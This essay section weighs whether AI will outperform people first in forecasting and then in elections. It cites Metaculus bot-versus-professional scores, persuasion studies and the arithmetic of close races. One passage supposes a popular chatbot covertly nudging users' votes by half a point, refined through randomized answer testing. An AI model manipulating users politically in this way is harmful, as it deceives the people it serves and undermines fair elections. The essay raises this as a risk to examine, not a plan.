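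Forecasting is a good test of the argument that an AI advantage would appear first where success can be checked. Each question has a clear answer, and a program can forecast hundreds of events a year without controlling any of them. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of its best professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The table gives the bots' average score against the professionals, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

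| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in the summer is far too small to show that either team was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Combining many bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

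AI has also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions each season, such as who would win Nepal's election. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in the spring of 2026 and an AI system came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August a bot led the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AFP reported that AI systems held the top two places by the end. Luck can easily decide the winner of a contest with so few questions, so the team comparison is better evidence.

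De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters on the institute's benchmark. The projection in *AI is Not Normal Technology* had been for parity in mid-2027.

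That essay also says events are already proving Narayanan and Kapoor wrong, partly because AI forecasts better than the median member of the public. But their prediction was about trained people. AI has caught up with trained people surprisingly quickly but hasn't clearly passed them, so the prediction could still be right.

What happens next will be more informative. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) sets out two possibilities: AI will level off at or slightly above human performance if people are already near a fundamental limit, or far surpass people if they aren't. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives an example of people mistaking a limit on their own ability for a fundamental one. Progress on predicting protein shapes stalled at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

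In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) criticize the usual division of errors into reducible and irreducible ones. The limit to prediction can depend on the information available. For example, an election forecaster who has only public polls makes some errors that better turnout data would prevent.

Unlike proteins, however, political rivals respond to predictions. *Why prediction is pointless* presents a skeptical argument that rivals will second-guess each other until political results, like stock prices, resemble random walks. If a party learns it is about to lose a district, it can send more money there, which makes the forecast less accurate. If both parties have excellent forecasts, close elections could become even harder to predict.

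Good forecasts are also of limited use for winning. A forecaster who correctly gives each candidate a 50% chance may have no idea which advertisement would improve either candidate's chances. A campaign can use better forecasts to decide where to spend its money, but it still has to know how that spending will affect voters.

### Voting and self-interest

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They pointed out that participants in many persuasion tests give up nothing, or only a small sum such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity.

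*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies with a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 usually out-persuaded people in debates when it had personal information, and also mentions suicides linked to chatbots. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-4 could persuade anyone to make a sacrifice. The deaths are evidence that conversations with AI can contribute to terrible harm, but individual cases don't show that AI is better than trained people at persuading others to act against their interests.

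The prediction could be correct and still have little bearing on elections. One vote almost never decides who wins, so someone who votes for a candidate whose policies would cost them £1,000 a year doesn't lose that money because of their own vote. They may lose almost nothing by changing their vote, unless it upsets their friends or conflicts with their sense of who they are. Millions of people can together choose a government that makes them poorer, even though none of them loses much through their own vote. An AI system could therefore change an election even if it couldn't talk anyone into giving up their savings.

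### Small advantages in close elections

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a small advantage in persuasion could be enough to gain power. A half-point shift in the margin can decide a tied race, but detecting an effect that small would take about a thousand races in each group. AI could therefore decide an important election years before anyone could show that it had. This is the best reason to doubt that an AI advantage would appear later in elections than in most other contests.

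Winning repeatedly is much harder than winning once. A party with a 55% chance in each of five otherwise tied elections has only a 5% chance of winning all five, compared with 3% for a party with no advantage. To have an even chance of winning them all, it would need an 87% chance in each, which requires an advantage of about 4.5 points in the margin every time. A small advantage can decide one close election, but it isn't lasting enough to be strategic.

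Rivals could also cancel out the advantage by using similar tools. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests this could fail against AI companies, because they can reach almost a billion people through their chatbots and a campaign can't buy that kind of access. If an assistant talked to 30% of a country's voters and moved them by a lasting half point toward one candidate, the margin would change by 0.3 points, and the candidate's chance of winning a tied race would rise to 53%. The effect on each person would be too small for them to notice.

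A company with a popular assistant would also have better feedback than any campaign. It could randomly vary the assistant's answers, see what millions of users said weeks later, and use the results to persuade people better. The essay describes this opportunity for abuse but gives no example of a company taking it. Employees or outside testers could discover a deliberate bias, and users could switch to a competitor. The danger would be greatest if one assistant had most of the audience and outsiders couldn't examine how it answered political questions.

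### Power gained by winning office

A campaign advantage can turn into a governing advantage even if AI is no better than people at governing. A party that wins lawfully can appoint judges and election officials, direct public spending, and in some places redraw electoral districts. Even a narrow victory can therefore make later ones easier.

A party normally loses votes by holding office. An AI advantage of half a point would raise the average governing party's chance of winning an otherwise tied election only from 13% to 16%. The party could overcome those losses by changing the rules in its favor, but the Republican maps of 2026 show that this can fail when enough voters turn against a party. The risk is much higher where a government can also disqualify opponents or control the vote count.

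An AI advantage in elections could matter most where courts and election officials are weakest. AI might contribute only the last half percentage point needed to win, and the winner could then do the rest with the ordinary powers of office.

### AI that improves itself

These arguments about order all rest on the assumption that AI has to learn each kind of task partly from feedback on that task. Bostrom's chapter describes an alternative, in which a system that was very good at AI research could use that ability to acquire other skills, including social ones. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still thinks his gradual view of AI is correct, but makes an exception for a future break in the trend, such as AI rapidly improving itself.

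Language models already transfer skills between tasks to some extent. They can argue persuasively without having practised in elections, and de Neufville links their better forecasts to the same general progress that let them solve open mathematical problems. If this transfer became much stronger, AI could gain an advantage in elections and in governing at nearly the same time.

But greater intelligence wouldn't provide all the missing information. No record shows which voters would respond to a call, and nobody knows in October what news will break in the last week of the campaign. A better system could design more informative experiments, but it would still have to wait for voters to react.

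### Evidence that would distinguish these views

Forecasting results would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are near the limit only if the bots beat the professionals by a clear margin for several seasons in a row. If the bots' margin stayed close to zero for years while AI kept improving at mathematics, the claim would look much stronger.

To test Barak and Edelman's view, researchers could give every campaign the same AI tools and randomly assign each one an AI or a human manager. Detecting a two-point difference in the margin would take about 63 races in each group, which is feasible in local elections. If the campaigns with AI managers did clearly better, that would be evidence that AI is better than people at planning a campaign, and not only at writing its advertisements. If no difference that large appeared, the result would fit Barak and Edelman's expectation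 that people with good tools can keep up.

Researchers could test whether a clearly defined victory matters in itself by comparing elections with government tasks that have better feedback, such as enrolling people in health insurance. If AI improved enrollment well before it helped campaigns win more votes, that would suggest that frequent feedback matters more than a defined victory. If AI helped campaigns well before it improved enrollment, that would support the argument that its advantage appears first where victory is clearly defined. This evidence would be especially convincing if AI also helped campaigns win votes in countries where they can collect little data, because it would have had little feedback to learn from.
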